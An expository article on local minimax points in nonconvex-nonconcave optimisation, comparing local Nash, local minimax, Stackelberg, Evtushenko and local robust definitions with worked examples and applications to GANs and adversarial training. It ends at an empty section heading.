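# Local minimax points: what counts as a local solution in nonconvex minimax optimisation, and what it means for training adversarial models

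## Minimax problems and why the order of play matters

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem with one score and two players who want opposite things from it. The min-player chooses $x$ to make the score $f(x,y)$ small, and the max-player chooses $y$ to make it large:

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{y\in Y}\ f(x,y).$$

The formula also sets the order of play, in which the min-player chooses $x$ first and the max-player sees it and replies with the $y$ that maximises the score. Anticipating this, the min-player picks the $x$ for which that maximum is smallest. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. Who leads makes no difference for the well-behaved scores of classical theory, but for the scores neural networks produce, it affects both what counts as a solution and which training methods find one. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality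 in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, proposed the "local minimax point", a definition of a local solution that accounts for this order.

### Two problems from machine learning

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random noise into fake samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the first to counterfeiters and the second to the police. Their objective is

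$$\min_G\ \max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log D(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $s$ is a real sample, $z$ is noise, $G(z)$ is the fake sample made from it and $D$ is the discriminator's probability. In the general notation $x$ stands for the generator's weights and $y$ for the discriminator's.

Adversarial training aims at classifiers that still give the right answer after an attacker has altered the input slightly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

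$$\min_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}_{(s,c)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ L(\theta,\,s+\delta,\,c)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ holds the classifier's weights, $s$ is an input with correct label $c$, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a perturbation from an allowed set $\mathcal S$. In their experiments, $\mathcal S$ lets each pixel change by at most a fixed amount. So $x$ is $\theta$, and $y$ is the collection of perturbations, one for each training example.

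In both cases, the model the developer wants to keep moves first. The generator has to perform well against any discriminator, and the classifier has to withstand attacks that come after its release. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) describes both problems this way, with the min-player as leader and the max-player as follower.

Early in GAN training, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that the generator gets almost no gradient from the formula above. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The two players then no longer optimise the same function in opposite directions, so the minimax formula describes such a GAN only approximately.

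### The value function

Suppose the max-player always replies perfectly. What the min-player then faces is a function of $x$ alone, the value function:

$$\varphi(x)=\max_{y\in Y} f(x,y).$$

A global minimax point, or Stackelberg equilibrium, is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ in which $x^*$ minimises $\varphi$ and $y^*$ is a best reply to $x^*$.

For the GAN, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out $\varphi$ exactly, under the idealisation that the discriminator may be any function at all. If $p_{\text{data}}$ is the density of real samples and $p_g$ that of the generator's, the best discriminator answers $p_{\text{data}}(s)/(p_{\text{data}}(s)+p_g(s))$. Substituting this gives

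$$\varphi(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide. The lowest possible value is therefore $-\log 4$, attained only by a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly. In adversarial training, $\varphi(\theta)$ is the average loss under the worst allowed attack, so a value close to zero guarantees a low average loss under every allowed attack.

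In principle, this turns a two-player problem into ordinary minimisation. But evaluating $\varphi$ takes a lot of computation, because each evaluation means solving the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that training the discriminator to its optimum at every step would be too slow and, on a finite dataset, would cause overfitting. They instead alternated $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step, and used $k=1$ in their experiments.

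### When the order can be ignored

Let the max-player commit first instead. The value becomes $\max_y\min_x f(x,y)$, and it can never exceed the original one. For any particular $x'$ and $y'$,

$$\min_x f(x,y')\ \le\ f(x',y')\ \le\ \max_y f(x',y),$$

and the inequality survives when each player chooses the best $x'$ and $y'$. In words, moving second never hurts. If the two values are equal and the players can attain them, the game has a saddle point, also called a Nash equilibrium: a pair from which neither player gains by moving alone.

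In 1928, John von Neumann proved that the minimax and maximin values are equal when the score is linear in each player's choice. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved equality under much weaker conditions. Both sets of choices must be convex, and at least one must be compact (in finite dimensions, closed and bounded). The score must be quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in $x$ for each fixed $y$, and quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in $y$ for each fixed $x$. Quasi-convex means that for every $c$, the set of $x$ scoring at most $c$ is convex. Semicontinuity is a one-sided form of continuity. Most people use a simpler special case, stated in *EXOTIC* (2025), in which the score is continuous, convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and both sets are compact and convex.

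The local theory adds almost nothing in this convex-concave case, because every local solution is also a global one. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that an interior point is stationary (both players' gradients are zero) exactly when it is a saddle point, and exactly when it is a local minimax point.

### When it cannot

Let $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where $x$ and $y$ can be any real numbers. If the min-player moves first and picks $x$, the max-player can answer $y=\pi/2-x$ and make $f$ equal to 1. So $\varphi(x)=1$ for every $x$, and the min-max value is 1. If the max-player moves first and picks $y$, the min-player can answer $x=-\pi/2-y$, so the max-min value is $-1$. Whoever moves second can always get their best possible value. No saddle point exists, because a saddle point would make the min-max and max-min values equal.

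Convexity in $x$ alone does not make the order of play irrelevant. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function $(x-y)^2$ is convex in both variables, rather than concave in $y$. If the min-player moves first, its best choice is $x=1/2$, and the max-player then picks either endpoint, giving a value of 1/4. If the min-player moves second, it can match $y$ and keep the value at 0.

Randomising closes the gap between the two orders of play. If the min-player in the sine game tosses a coin between $x=0$ and $x=\pi$, the expected score is $\tfrac12\sin y+\tfrac12\sin(y+\pi)=0$ for every $y$. The max-player can do the same, so both orders give 0. Jin and colleagues cite a 1952 theorem by Irving Glicksberg that extends this result to continuous scores on compact sets. But the players must then optimise over probability distributions, which is an infinite-dimensional problem. Jin and colleagues also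 prove that a large enough finite collection of $x$'s, judged by its average score, comes close to the randomised solution. For a GAN, that would mean training many generators, while developers usually want one.

The GAN falls between the two cases. If the generator could produce any distribution and the discriminator could be any function, the objective would be linear in the generator's distribution and concave in the discriminator, and both orders would give $-\log 4$. The order would still affect which generators are optimal. A generator that moves first must reproduce the data distribution to reach this value. If it moves second, the discriminator is already fixed at 1/2 everywhere, and all generators score the same, including one that always produces the same image. With real networks the objective is nonconvex in the generator's weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the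 usual conditions for swapping min and max fail, as the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

Ian Goodfellow explained in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that when the generator moves second, its best reply to a given discriminator is to map all noise to the single sample which that discriminator scores as most likely to be real. This is called mode collapse. It is usually partial, with the generator producing many images with the same colours or many views of the same dog. Goodfellow suggested, but did not claim to have shown, that one cause may be training that drifts into this wrong order of play.

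### Gradients, saddles and the standard training rule

Training works with slopes. The gradient $\nabla_x f$ collects the slopes of $f$ in the directions of $x$, and $\nabla_y f$ those in the directions of $y$. A stationary point is one where both are zero. Second derivatives describe curvature, and they come in three blocks:

$$A=\nabla^2_{xx}f,\qquad B=\nabla^2_{yy}f,\qquad C=\nabla^2_{xy}f.$$

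$A$ is the curvature when only $x$ moves, and $B$ is the curvature when only $y$ moves. $C$ measures how a move by one player changes the slope in the other player's variable.

The sine game shows why $C$ matters. The point $(0,\pi/2)$ is a global minimax point where both slopes are zero and $A=B=C=-1$. $B$ should be negative there, since the max-player is at a peak. $A$ is negative because with $y$ fixed at $\pi/2$ the score is $\cos x$, which puts the min-player at a peak too. The min-player could lower the score by moving either way, but only until the max-player replies with $y=\pi/2-x$, which brings the score back to 1. Judging the min-player's position by $A$ alone would therefore reject a point that solves the problem.

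The word "saddle" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In ordinary minimisation it means a stationary point that is neither a minimum nor a maximum, which one wants to escape. In a game it means the equilibrium defined earlier, which is often the goal. The function $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle at the origin in both senses. The function $y^2-x^2$ has one there only in the minimisation sense, because each player gains by leaving. Sion uses the game sense. Mądry and colleagues call their min-max formula a "saddle point problem", whether or not it has a saddle point.

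The standard way to train on a minimax problem is gradient descent ascent (GDA), in which $x$ steps down its gradient while $y$ steps up its own:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\frac{\eta}{\gamma}\,\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t,y_t).$$

Let $\eta$ be the max-player's step size and $\gamma$ the learning-rate ratio, which is the max-player's step size divided by the min-player's (some papers write $\tau$). When $\gamma=1$, the GDA update rule doesn't make either player the leader, because swapping the players and flipping the sign of $f$ gives the same rule. Goodfellow made this point in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, writing that practitioners hope the method will behave like min-max but that it often behaves like max-min. A large $\gamma$ restores the order of play by giving the max-player time to respond. For small $\eta$, it has nearly the same effect as taking $\gamma$ ascent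 steps in $y$ for each descent step in $x$. GDA can also cycle without converging, or converge to points that solve neither the min-max nor the max-min problem.

### Why settle for a local solution

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. When $f$ does not depend on $y$, the problem is ordinary nonconvex minimisation, which is already NP-hard. People who train networks by minimisation therefore accept local minima. The natural counterpart for minimax problems is a local solution, but it has several competing definitions.

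Results from 2026 complicate the analogy. The table shows how many queries (evaluations of $f$ or its gradient) a method needs on a bounded domain in dimension $d$ to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

| Score | What a method can look for | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | A global solution | Polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Nonconvex in $x$, no $y$ | A stationary point | On the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
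| Nonconvex in $x$, concave in $y$ | A local solution | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Nonconvex in $x$, nonconcave in $y$ | A stationary point | Exponential in $d$, in the worst case |

The last row shows the new result, which Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* for scores on a box, with each player's choices constrained separately. Their bound holds even when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with $d$ and the method has unlimited computing time between queries.

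A few months earlier, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) had shown in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the same search is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The best-known example is computing Nash equilibria. The earlier proof by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis needed a constraint linking $x$ to $y$, which GANs do not have. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026), by the team that proved the query bound, then showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

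Bernasconi and Castiglioni also explain the contrast with minimisation. Each small step of gradient descent lowers $f$, so $f$ measures progress. GDA has no such built-in measure, because one player's step can undo the other's.

These results show that no method can guarantee reaching a stationary point quickly for every objective. Every local minimax point is stationary, so the same limit applies to finding local minimax points. These are worst-case results and do not show how hard any particular GAN is to train, but they do mean that a local definition cannot come with a general guarantee that training will reach such a point. The definition is mainly useful for judging the point where training has stopped.

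Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan first posted their paper in February 2019 as *Minmax Optimization: Stable Limit Points of Gradient Descent Ascent are Locally Optimal*, a title that emphasised the training rule over the definition. By December 2019 they had changed the title to *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, which was also the title of a contributed talk at the NeurIPS workshop "Bridging Game Theory and Deep Learning". The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020, and they posted a revised version that August. They thank Guojun Zhang and Yaoliang Yu for spotting a technical problem in an earlier version, in the condition on second derivatives that every local minimax point must meet, so the later text is the better source for that condition.

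## Which definition of a local solution to use

For problems where the min-player moves first, such as GANs and adversarial training, the best available definition of a local solution is the local minimax point of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan. Seven years after it first appeared, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) still use it in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* as the standard a training method should meet. The main alternative, the local Nash equilibrium, is easier to check but doesn't account for the order of play. A few other definitions do, and they differ from the local minimax point only on particular functions. However, some problems have no local minimax point, and a problem's global solution is not always one.

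### Local Nash equilibria

Before 2019, most theoretical work on this kind of training looked for local Nash equilibria. Jin and colleagues cite two 2018 papers on GDA as examples, one by Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas and one by Eric Mazumdar and Lillian Ratliff. A point $(x^*,y^*)$ is a local Nash equilibrium if, for some $\delta>0$,

$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ f(x,y^*)\qquad\text{whenever } \|x-x^*\|\le\delta \text{ and } \|y-y^*\|\le\delta.$$

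At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by a small move while the other stays still. For a smooth score, this requires both gradients to be zero, the curvature $A$ not to be negative in any direction, and the curvature $B$ not to be positive in any direction. A stationary point qualifies if $A$ is strictly positive and $B$ strictly negative in every direction. These conditions don't involve the cross block $C$, so they can be checked with separate minimisation and maximisation tests.

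Some very simple functions, however, have no local Nash equilibrium. The stationary points of $\sin(x+y)$ lie on the lines $x+y=\pi/2+k\pi$, where $k$ is any whole number. On each line $A$ and $B$ are equal, with both $-1$ where the sine is $1$ and both $+1$ where it is $-1$. A local Nash equilibrium needs $A\ge 0$ and $B\le 0$, so no point in the plane qualifies. Yet the function is smooth and bounded, and its min-max problem has infinitely many global solutions. Under the local Nash definition, a training run on this function would count as a failure wherever it stopped.

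The definition wrongly assumes that the max-player stays still. The max-player's response can cancel the min-player's gain, as it does at the peaks of the sine game. Similarly, a change to the classifier's weights that lowers the loss on the current perturbations may achieve nothing once the attacker finds new ones.

### The local minimax point

Jin and colleagues' definition gives the max-player a reply. A point $(x^*,y^*)$ is a local minimax point if there are a $\delta_0>0$ and a radius function $h$, with $h(\delta)\to 0$ as $\delta\to 0$, such that for every $\delta\le\delta_0$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

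$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x,y')\ \ge\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \text{ for some } y' \text{ within } h(\delta) \text{ of } y^*.$$

The left-hand inequality is the same as in the local Nash definition, which requires $y^*$ to do at least as well against $x^*$ as any nearby reply. But the right-hand inequality lets the max-player respond after the min-player moves to $x$, and requires some reply $y'$ within $h(\delta)$ of $y^*$ to give a score at least as high as the original one. A global minimax point satisfies the same two inequalities without the limits on distance.

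Take $f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$ at the origin, which is Jin and colleagues' own example. If $y$ stays at 0, the score is $-x^2$, so the min-player gains by moving either way and the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. If $x$ stays at 0, the score is $-y^2$, so $y=0$ is the max-player's best reply and the left-hand inequality holds. Now let the min-player move to $x$ and the max-player copy the move, so that $y=x$. The score becomes

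$$-x^2+5x^2-x^2=3x^2,$$

which is above the value of 0 at the origin. The right-hand inequality therefore holds with $h(\delta)=\delta$, and the origin is a local minimax point. Copying is not even the best reply. The max-player does better with $y=5x/2$, which gives $21x^2/4$, and a reply about a fifth as long as the min-player's move is already enough to bring the score back to 0.

The definition allows the two players different radii because, if both had the same radius $\delta$, whether a point qualified could depend on the units. Suppose we measure $y$ in units a tenth the size, so that the same reply becomes a number ten times larger. The function above becomes $-x^2+xy/2-y^2/100$. Copying the min-player's move now gives $-0.51x^2$, and no shorter reply does better. The max-player has to go to $y=10x$ to get back to $3x^2$. With equal radii, the origin would be a solution in the original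 units but not in the new ones. Letting $h$ be any function that shrinks to zero removes this problem, because the ratio between the two radii can then be as large as necessary. (Calm local minimax points, a narrower class, put a fixed limit on that ratio.) Jin and colleagues show that requiring $h$ to be continuous, or to increase steadily with $\delta$, would not change which points qualify.

The requirement that $h$ shrink to zero keeps the definition local. Consider

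$$f(x,y)=0.2\,xy-\cos y,\qquad -1\le x\le 1,\quad -2\pi\le y\le 2\pi.$$

At $x=0$ the score has two peaks of height 1 in $y$, at $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. Moving $x$ to the left lowers the peak near $\pi$ and raises the one near $-\pi$, and moving it to the right does the opposite. When $h$ shrinks to zero with $\delta$, the max-player can make only a tiny reply to a tiny move by the min-player and cannot reach the other peak, so $(0,\pi)$ fails the test. If $h$ could stay at $2\pi$ however small $\delta$ became, $(0,\pi)$ would pass, because the max-player could answer any small move to the left by jumping a distance of $2\pi$ to the other peak. But the min-player's slope at $(0,\pi)$ is $0.2\pi\approx 0.63$, so a training rule that takes small steps would not stay there.

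In the sine game, the points with $x+y=\pi/2+2\pi k$, where $k$ is any integer, are local minimax points. The score is at its maximum there, and the max-player can undo any move by the min-player with an equal and opposite one, so $h(\delta)=\delta$ works. Points where the sine equals $-1$ are not local minimax points, because the max-player's reply there is the worst possible. They would be the solutions if the max-player moved first.

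Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, so switching from the first definition to the second loses no solutions. Setting $h(\delta)=0$ gives the max-player no room to reply, which reduces the local minimax definition to the local Nash one. A point that is a local solution for both orders of play is a local Nash equilibrium.

### Constraints on the players

When the players must stay inside sets $X$ and $Y$, the definition is the same except that every move and reply has to stay inside them too. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, illustrate this with fair classification, where the aim is to keep the loss low on whichever category of data does worst. The max-player puts a weight $y$ between 0 and 1 on the first category and $1-y$ on the second. With losses $x-x^3$ and $-x^3$, the score is

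$$f(x,y)=y\,(x-x^3)+(1-y)(-x^3)=-x^3+xy.$$

At $(0,0)$ all the weight is on the second category. If the weight stays there, the min-player can lower the score by increasing $x$, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. But increasing $x$ makes the first category the worse one, and the max-player can respond by shifting some weight to it. With weight $\delta\le 1$ on the first category, the score is $x(\delta-x^2)$, which is not negative for any $x$ between 0 and $\delta$. Decreasing $x$ raises the score even if the max-player doesn't respond. So $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point.

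In some problems the max-player's options depend on what the min-player has done. For example, a network attacker may only be able to attack the routes that the operator uses. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) states Dai and Zhang's definition for this case, which requires the reply $y'$ to be one that the new $x$ allows. In such problems, the rule that moving second never hurts can fail. Solving them can be NP-hard even when the score is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$ and the only coupling is a linear inequality.

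### The same definition as a minimisation

Jin and colleagues also put the definition in a form that is often easier to work with. Let

$$g_\varepsilon(x)=\max_{\|y-y^*\|\le\varepsilon} f(x,y)$$

be the best value the max-player can reach without going further than $\varepsilon$ from $y^*$. It is a local copy of the value function $\varphi$. If $f$ is continuous, $(x^*,y^*)$ is a local minimax point exactly when $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*,\cdot)$ and $x^*$ is a local minimum of $g_\varepsilon$ for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon>0$.

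To get from the definition to this form, fix a small $\varepsilon$ and choose $\delta$ so small that $h(\delta)\le\varepsilon$. By the definition, every $x$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ has a reply $y$ within $h(\delta)$ of $y^*$ such that $f(x,y)\ge f(x^*,y^*)$. That reply is also within $\varepsilon$ of $y^*$, so $g_\varepsilon(x)\ge f(x^*,y^*)=g_\varepsilon(x^*)$. Conversely, suppose that for each $\varepsilon$ the point $x^*$ minimises $g_\varepsilon$ within some distance $q(\varepsilon)$. Given $\delta$, let $h(\delta)$ be the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which $q(\varepsilon)\ge\delta$. This $h$ shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does because $q(\varepsilon)$ is positive for every $\varepsilon$.

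Guojun Zhang, Pascal Poupart and Yaoliang Yu simplified this further in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*. They removed the assumption that $f$ is continuous and proved that checking a single sequence of radii shrinking to zero is enough. Enlarging the max-player's radius can only raise $g_\varepsilon$ at other values of $x$, and it leaves $g_\varepsilon(x^*)$ unchanged as long as $y^*$ is still the best reply within the larger radius. So a point that passes at one small radius also passes at somewhat larger ones.

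The definition can be read in terms of incomplete information. The max-player knows $x$ exactly. The min-player knows roughly where the max-player is but not how far it will move, so it guards against the worst case at every small radius.

This form also makes the gap between local minimax and local Nash precise. For $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the function $g_\varepsilon$ is at least 0 for $|x|$ up to about $4.8\varepsilon$ and negative beyond that, so the region in which the origin minimises $g_\varepsilon$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$. If the same region worked for every $\varepsilon$, the point would be a local Nash equilibrium, as Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove for every score that is upper semicontinuous in $y$, which includes all continuous ones. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero in such a region would leave the max-player no room to reply, and the inequality $f(x,y^*)\ge f(x^*,y^*)$ would still hold.

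Whether a point is a local minimax point also does not depend on the norm, so the max-player's region can be a ball or a box. Nor does it depend on the coordinates, provided the change of coordinates is continuous, reversible and separate for each player. For example, a local minimax point remains one after one network's weights are rescaled. Both properties matter for neural networks because there is no natural way to measure distance between their weights.

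### Other definitions for sequential play

Yurii Evtushenko published a similar definition in a Soviet journal of computational mathematics in 1974. Jin and colleagues learned of it from Oleg Burdakov and compared it with theirs in an appendix. Under Evtushenko's definition, $(x^*,y^*)$ is a solution if it is a global minimax point when both players must stay inside some neighbourhood $W$ of it.

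A point can be a global minimax point on one neighbourhood $W$ but not on a smaller one, because shrinking $W$ takes replies away from the max-player. Local minima don't have this problem, since a point that is lowest in one neighbourhood is also lowest in every smaller one. In the cosine example, $(0,-\pi)$ is a global minimax point on the full region, so it is a solution in Evtushenko's sense. On the smaller region $-2\pi\le y\le 0$, which leaves out the peak at $\pi$, the min-player can lower the score by moving $x$ slightly to the right, and the max-player has no good reply. The point fails on this region and on every neighbourhood inside it, so whether it counts as a solution depends on the values of $f$ about $2\pi$ away. Every local minimax point is a solution in Evtushenko's sense, but the reverse is false, and his solutions need not even be stationary.

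Tanner Fiez, Benjamin Chasnov and Lillian Ratliff proposed another definition in 2019, at about the same time as Jin and colleagues proposed theirs. Their differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a stationary point where $B$ is negative definite and the Schur complement, the curvature in $x$ that remains after the max-player's reply, is positive definite. Jin and colleagues call this a strict local minimax point. When $B$ is negative definite, $f(x^*,\cdot)$ has a peak at $y^*$ that shifts smoothly to some $y(x)$ as $x$ moves. Zhang, Poupart and Yu show that $(x^*,y^*)$ is then a local minimax point exactly when $x^*$ is a local minimum of the peak's height, $f(x,y(x))$. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium also requires this height to curve strictly upwards at $x^*$.

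A computer can check whether a point meets this definition from the derivatives at that point, but the definition excludes flat and degenerate solutions. In the sine game, the peak has height 1 wherever the min-player goes, so its height never curves upwards and the definition excludes every solution.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) also gives a general definition. It fixes a neighbourhood for each player and requires $x^*$ to be the min-player's best choice within its neighbourhood when the max-player replies optimally within its own. The definition as written sets no limit on the size of the max-player's neighbourhood, so it has the same weakness as Evtushenko's. If that neighbourhood is the full range $-2\pi\le y\le 2\pi$, the point $(0,\pi)$ of the cosine example passes. The paper's results about training concern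 the differential version, which does not have this problem.

Zhang, Poupart and Yu also proposed a broader class, local robust points, in which each player guards against small unknown moves by the other. The class includes every local Nash equilibrium, every local minimax point and every local maximin point (the local solution when the max-player moves first).

The class of local robust points is too broad to define a solution. The origin is a local robust point of $-x^2+xy+y^2$, even though each player is in the worst spot available given the other's position, since $-x^2$ is at its highest for the min-player and $y^2$ is at its lowest for the max-player. If the max-player may be anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the origin, the min-player's worst case is $-x^2+\varepsilon|x|+\varepsilon^2$, which has a local minimum at $x=0$. The same argument applies to the max-player with the roles reversed.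 The origin is still robust if $xy$ is replaced by $0.001xy$, and stops being robust only if the term is removed.

The class of local robust points also depends on how one measures distance. Zhang, Poupart and Yu give a function, $-x_2^2+x_1y_1+x_2y_2+y_1^2$, whose origin is a local robust point when the players' uncertainty regions are boxes but not when they are round. In a box, the max-player can move the full distance in $y_1$ and $y_2$ at the same time. In a disc, moving along $y_2$ leaves less room along $y_1$, where the max-player gains more, so its response to a move in $x_2$ is too weak to stop the min-player from benefiting.

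Local robust points are more useful for describing where algorithms stop. Optimistic gradient descent is a variant of GDA that corrects each step using the previous gradient. For quadratic scores with one variable per player, the local robust points are exactly the points where this method can settle, except in degenerate cases.

The table applies each definition to four points. The cosine example is on the full region $-1\le x\le1$, $-2\pi\le y\le2\pi$.

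| Definition | What it requires | $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ at $(0,0)$ | $\sin(x+y)$ at $(0,\pi/2)$ | $0.2xy-\cos y$ at $(0,\pi)$ | $-x^2+xy+y^2$ at $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Nash equilibrium | No gain from a small move while the other player stays still | No | No | No | No |
| Differential Stackelberg equilibrium | The max-player is at a strict peak whose height curves upwards in $x$ | Yes | No | No | No |
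| Local minimax point | No gain for the min-player after a small reply | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evtushenko's definition | A global minimax point within some neighbourhood | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local robust point | Each player guards against small unknown moves by the other | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Global solutions that are not local ones

In ordinary minimisation a global minimum is always a local minimum, so a search for local minima cannot rule out the best answer. Minimax problems lack this guarantee. In the cosine example the value function near $x=0$ is approximately

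$$\varphi(x)\approx 1+0.2\pi|x|,$$

a V with its lowest point at $x=0$. The global minimax points are therefore $(0,\pi)$ and $(0,-\pi)$. Neither is stationary, so neither is a local minimax point. The min-player stays at $x=0$ only because two distant replies threaten it, one on each side, while a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ records only one of them. With that one reply alone, the min-player has an easy way to lower the score.

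The only local minimax points of this problem lie at the edges of the interval, which are the worst choices of $x$ because $\varphi$ grows with $|x|$. They are near $(-1,\,2.94)$ and $(1,-2.94)$. Inside the region, the only stationary point is the origin, which is not a local minimax point because $y=0$ is a local minimum in $y$. At the first edge point, the score is about 0.39. The max-player cannot raise it with a small change in $y$, but could raise it to about 1.65 by jumping to the other peak. Both points are also local Nash equilibria, so switching to the older definition would not help. A local minimax point protects against replies near the current one, but not necessarily against distant ones.

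A global minimax point can fail to be a local minimax point even when it is stationary. For $f=x^3y$ with both variables unconstrained, the max-player can make $f$ arbitrarily large whenever $x$ is not 0, so every point $(0,y)$ is a global minimax point. The point $(0,1)$ is also stationary. But if $y$ must stay within $\varepsilon<1$ of 1, it is always positive, and the min-player can lower $f$ by making $x$ negative, so $(0,1)$ is not a local minimax point. The point $(0,0)$ is both a global and a local minimax point, because the max-player can choose $y$ of either sign near 0. Zhang, Poupart and Yu built this example by replacing $x$ with $x^3$ in the function $xy$, a change of coordinates that makes $(0,1)$ stationary.

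### Problems without a local minimax point

If $f$ is continuous and both players choose from compact sets, a global minimax point always exists. A local one need not. Jin and colleagues prove this with

$$f(x,y)=y^2-2xy,\qquad -1\le x\le 1,\quad -1\le y\le 1.$$

For any fixed $x$ the score is a parabola in $y$ that opens upwards, so the max-player's local maxima can only be at the ends, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. At $y=1$ the score is $1-2x$, and the min-player can always lower it by increasing $x$, because $y=1$ is a local maximum only when $x<1$. Similarly, at $y=-1$ the score is $1+2x$, and the min-player can always lower it by decreasing $x$. In both cases the max-player cannot make up the loss with a small change in $y$, so no local minimax point exists.

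The value function is $\varphi(x)=1+2|x|$, which has its minimum at $x=0$. Again, two distant replies keep the min-player there. The origin is the only stationary point inside the square, and its $x$ is optimal, but $y=0$ is the max-player's worst reply to it. The objective is 0 at the origin, but its maximum over $y$ at $x=0$ is 1.

This is why stationarity alone is weak evidence that a point is a solution. According to *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization* (2024), a solution of the first-order conditions can be meaningless for the original problem unless the problem has a local minimax point. Some methods still aim only for stationarity because it is easier to guarantee. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) gives such guarantees under a condition that allows the max-player's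 stationary replies to be neither global nor local maxima. Such a method may stop where the max-player still has an obvious improvement nearby, so the point needs a further check before it is treated as a solution.

### When the global solution is also local

Jin and colleagues show that any global minimax point is a local minimax point if $f$ is twice differentiable and two conditions hold for every fixed $x$. Each local maximum of $f(x,\cdot)$ is also a global maximum, and $f(x,\cdot)$ is strongly concave around it (it curves downwards at no less than some fixed rate).

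The proof tracks how the max-player's peak near $y^*$ moves as $x$ changes. Strong concavity ensures that a small change in $x$ moves this peak by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Because every local maximum is a global one, the height of the nearby peak equals $\varphi(x)$, so the best nearby reply is as good as the best reply anywhere. A minimum of $\varphi$ is therefore also a minimum of the local version $g_\varepsilon$. A score that is strongly concave in $y$ everywhere meets the condition that every local maximum is global, and Jin and colleagues point to earlier results that establish similar properties for several machine learning problems. The cosine example fails this condition because its two peaks have different heights when $x\neq0$, so one of them is a local maximum but not a global one.

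Ma and colleagues found a weaker sufficient condition that gets closer to the cause. For every $x$ near $x^*$, the distance from $y^*$ to some best reply to $x$ must be at most a fixed multiple of $\|x-x^*\|$, though other best replies may be far away. In the cosine example, moving $x$ slightly left of $0$ makes the best reply jump from $\pi$ to near $-\pi$, so no such multiple exists.

They also show that the condition holds when $Y$ is convex, the gradients are well behaved and the score is gradient dominant in $y$. Gradient dominance means that the slope the max-player faces is at least proportional to its distance from the nearest best reply, so gradient ascent can get stuck only at a best reply. Without constraints on $y$, this is equivalent to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a common assumption in optimisation theory that is weaker than strong concavity and allows several best replies.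 According to the 2026 paper on game-stationary points, global conditions of this type may be difficult to satisfy in many applications. There is no obvious reason to expect gradient dominance for a discriminator network, whose objective is nonconcave in its weights.

Quadratic scores on the whole space are another safe case. For these scores, Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove that a global minimax point exists exactly when a local one does, and that a point is a local minimax point exactly when it is both stationary and a global minimax point. The function $y^2-2xy$ fits this rule. Without limits on $y$, the max-player can make it as large as it likes, so it has no global minimax point, and it has no local one either. The two notions differed in the earlier example because the function was restricted to a bounded square. Many papers test their ideas on quadratics, which can be misleading because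 the failures in the cosine example and $x^3y$ do not occur there.

### Letting the players randomise

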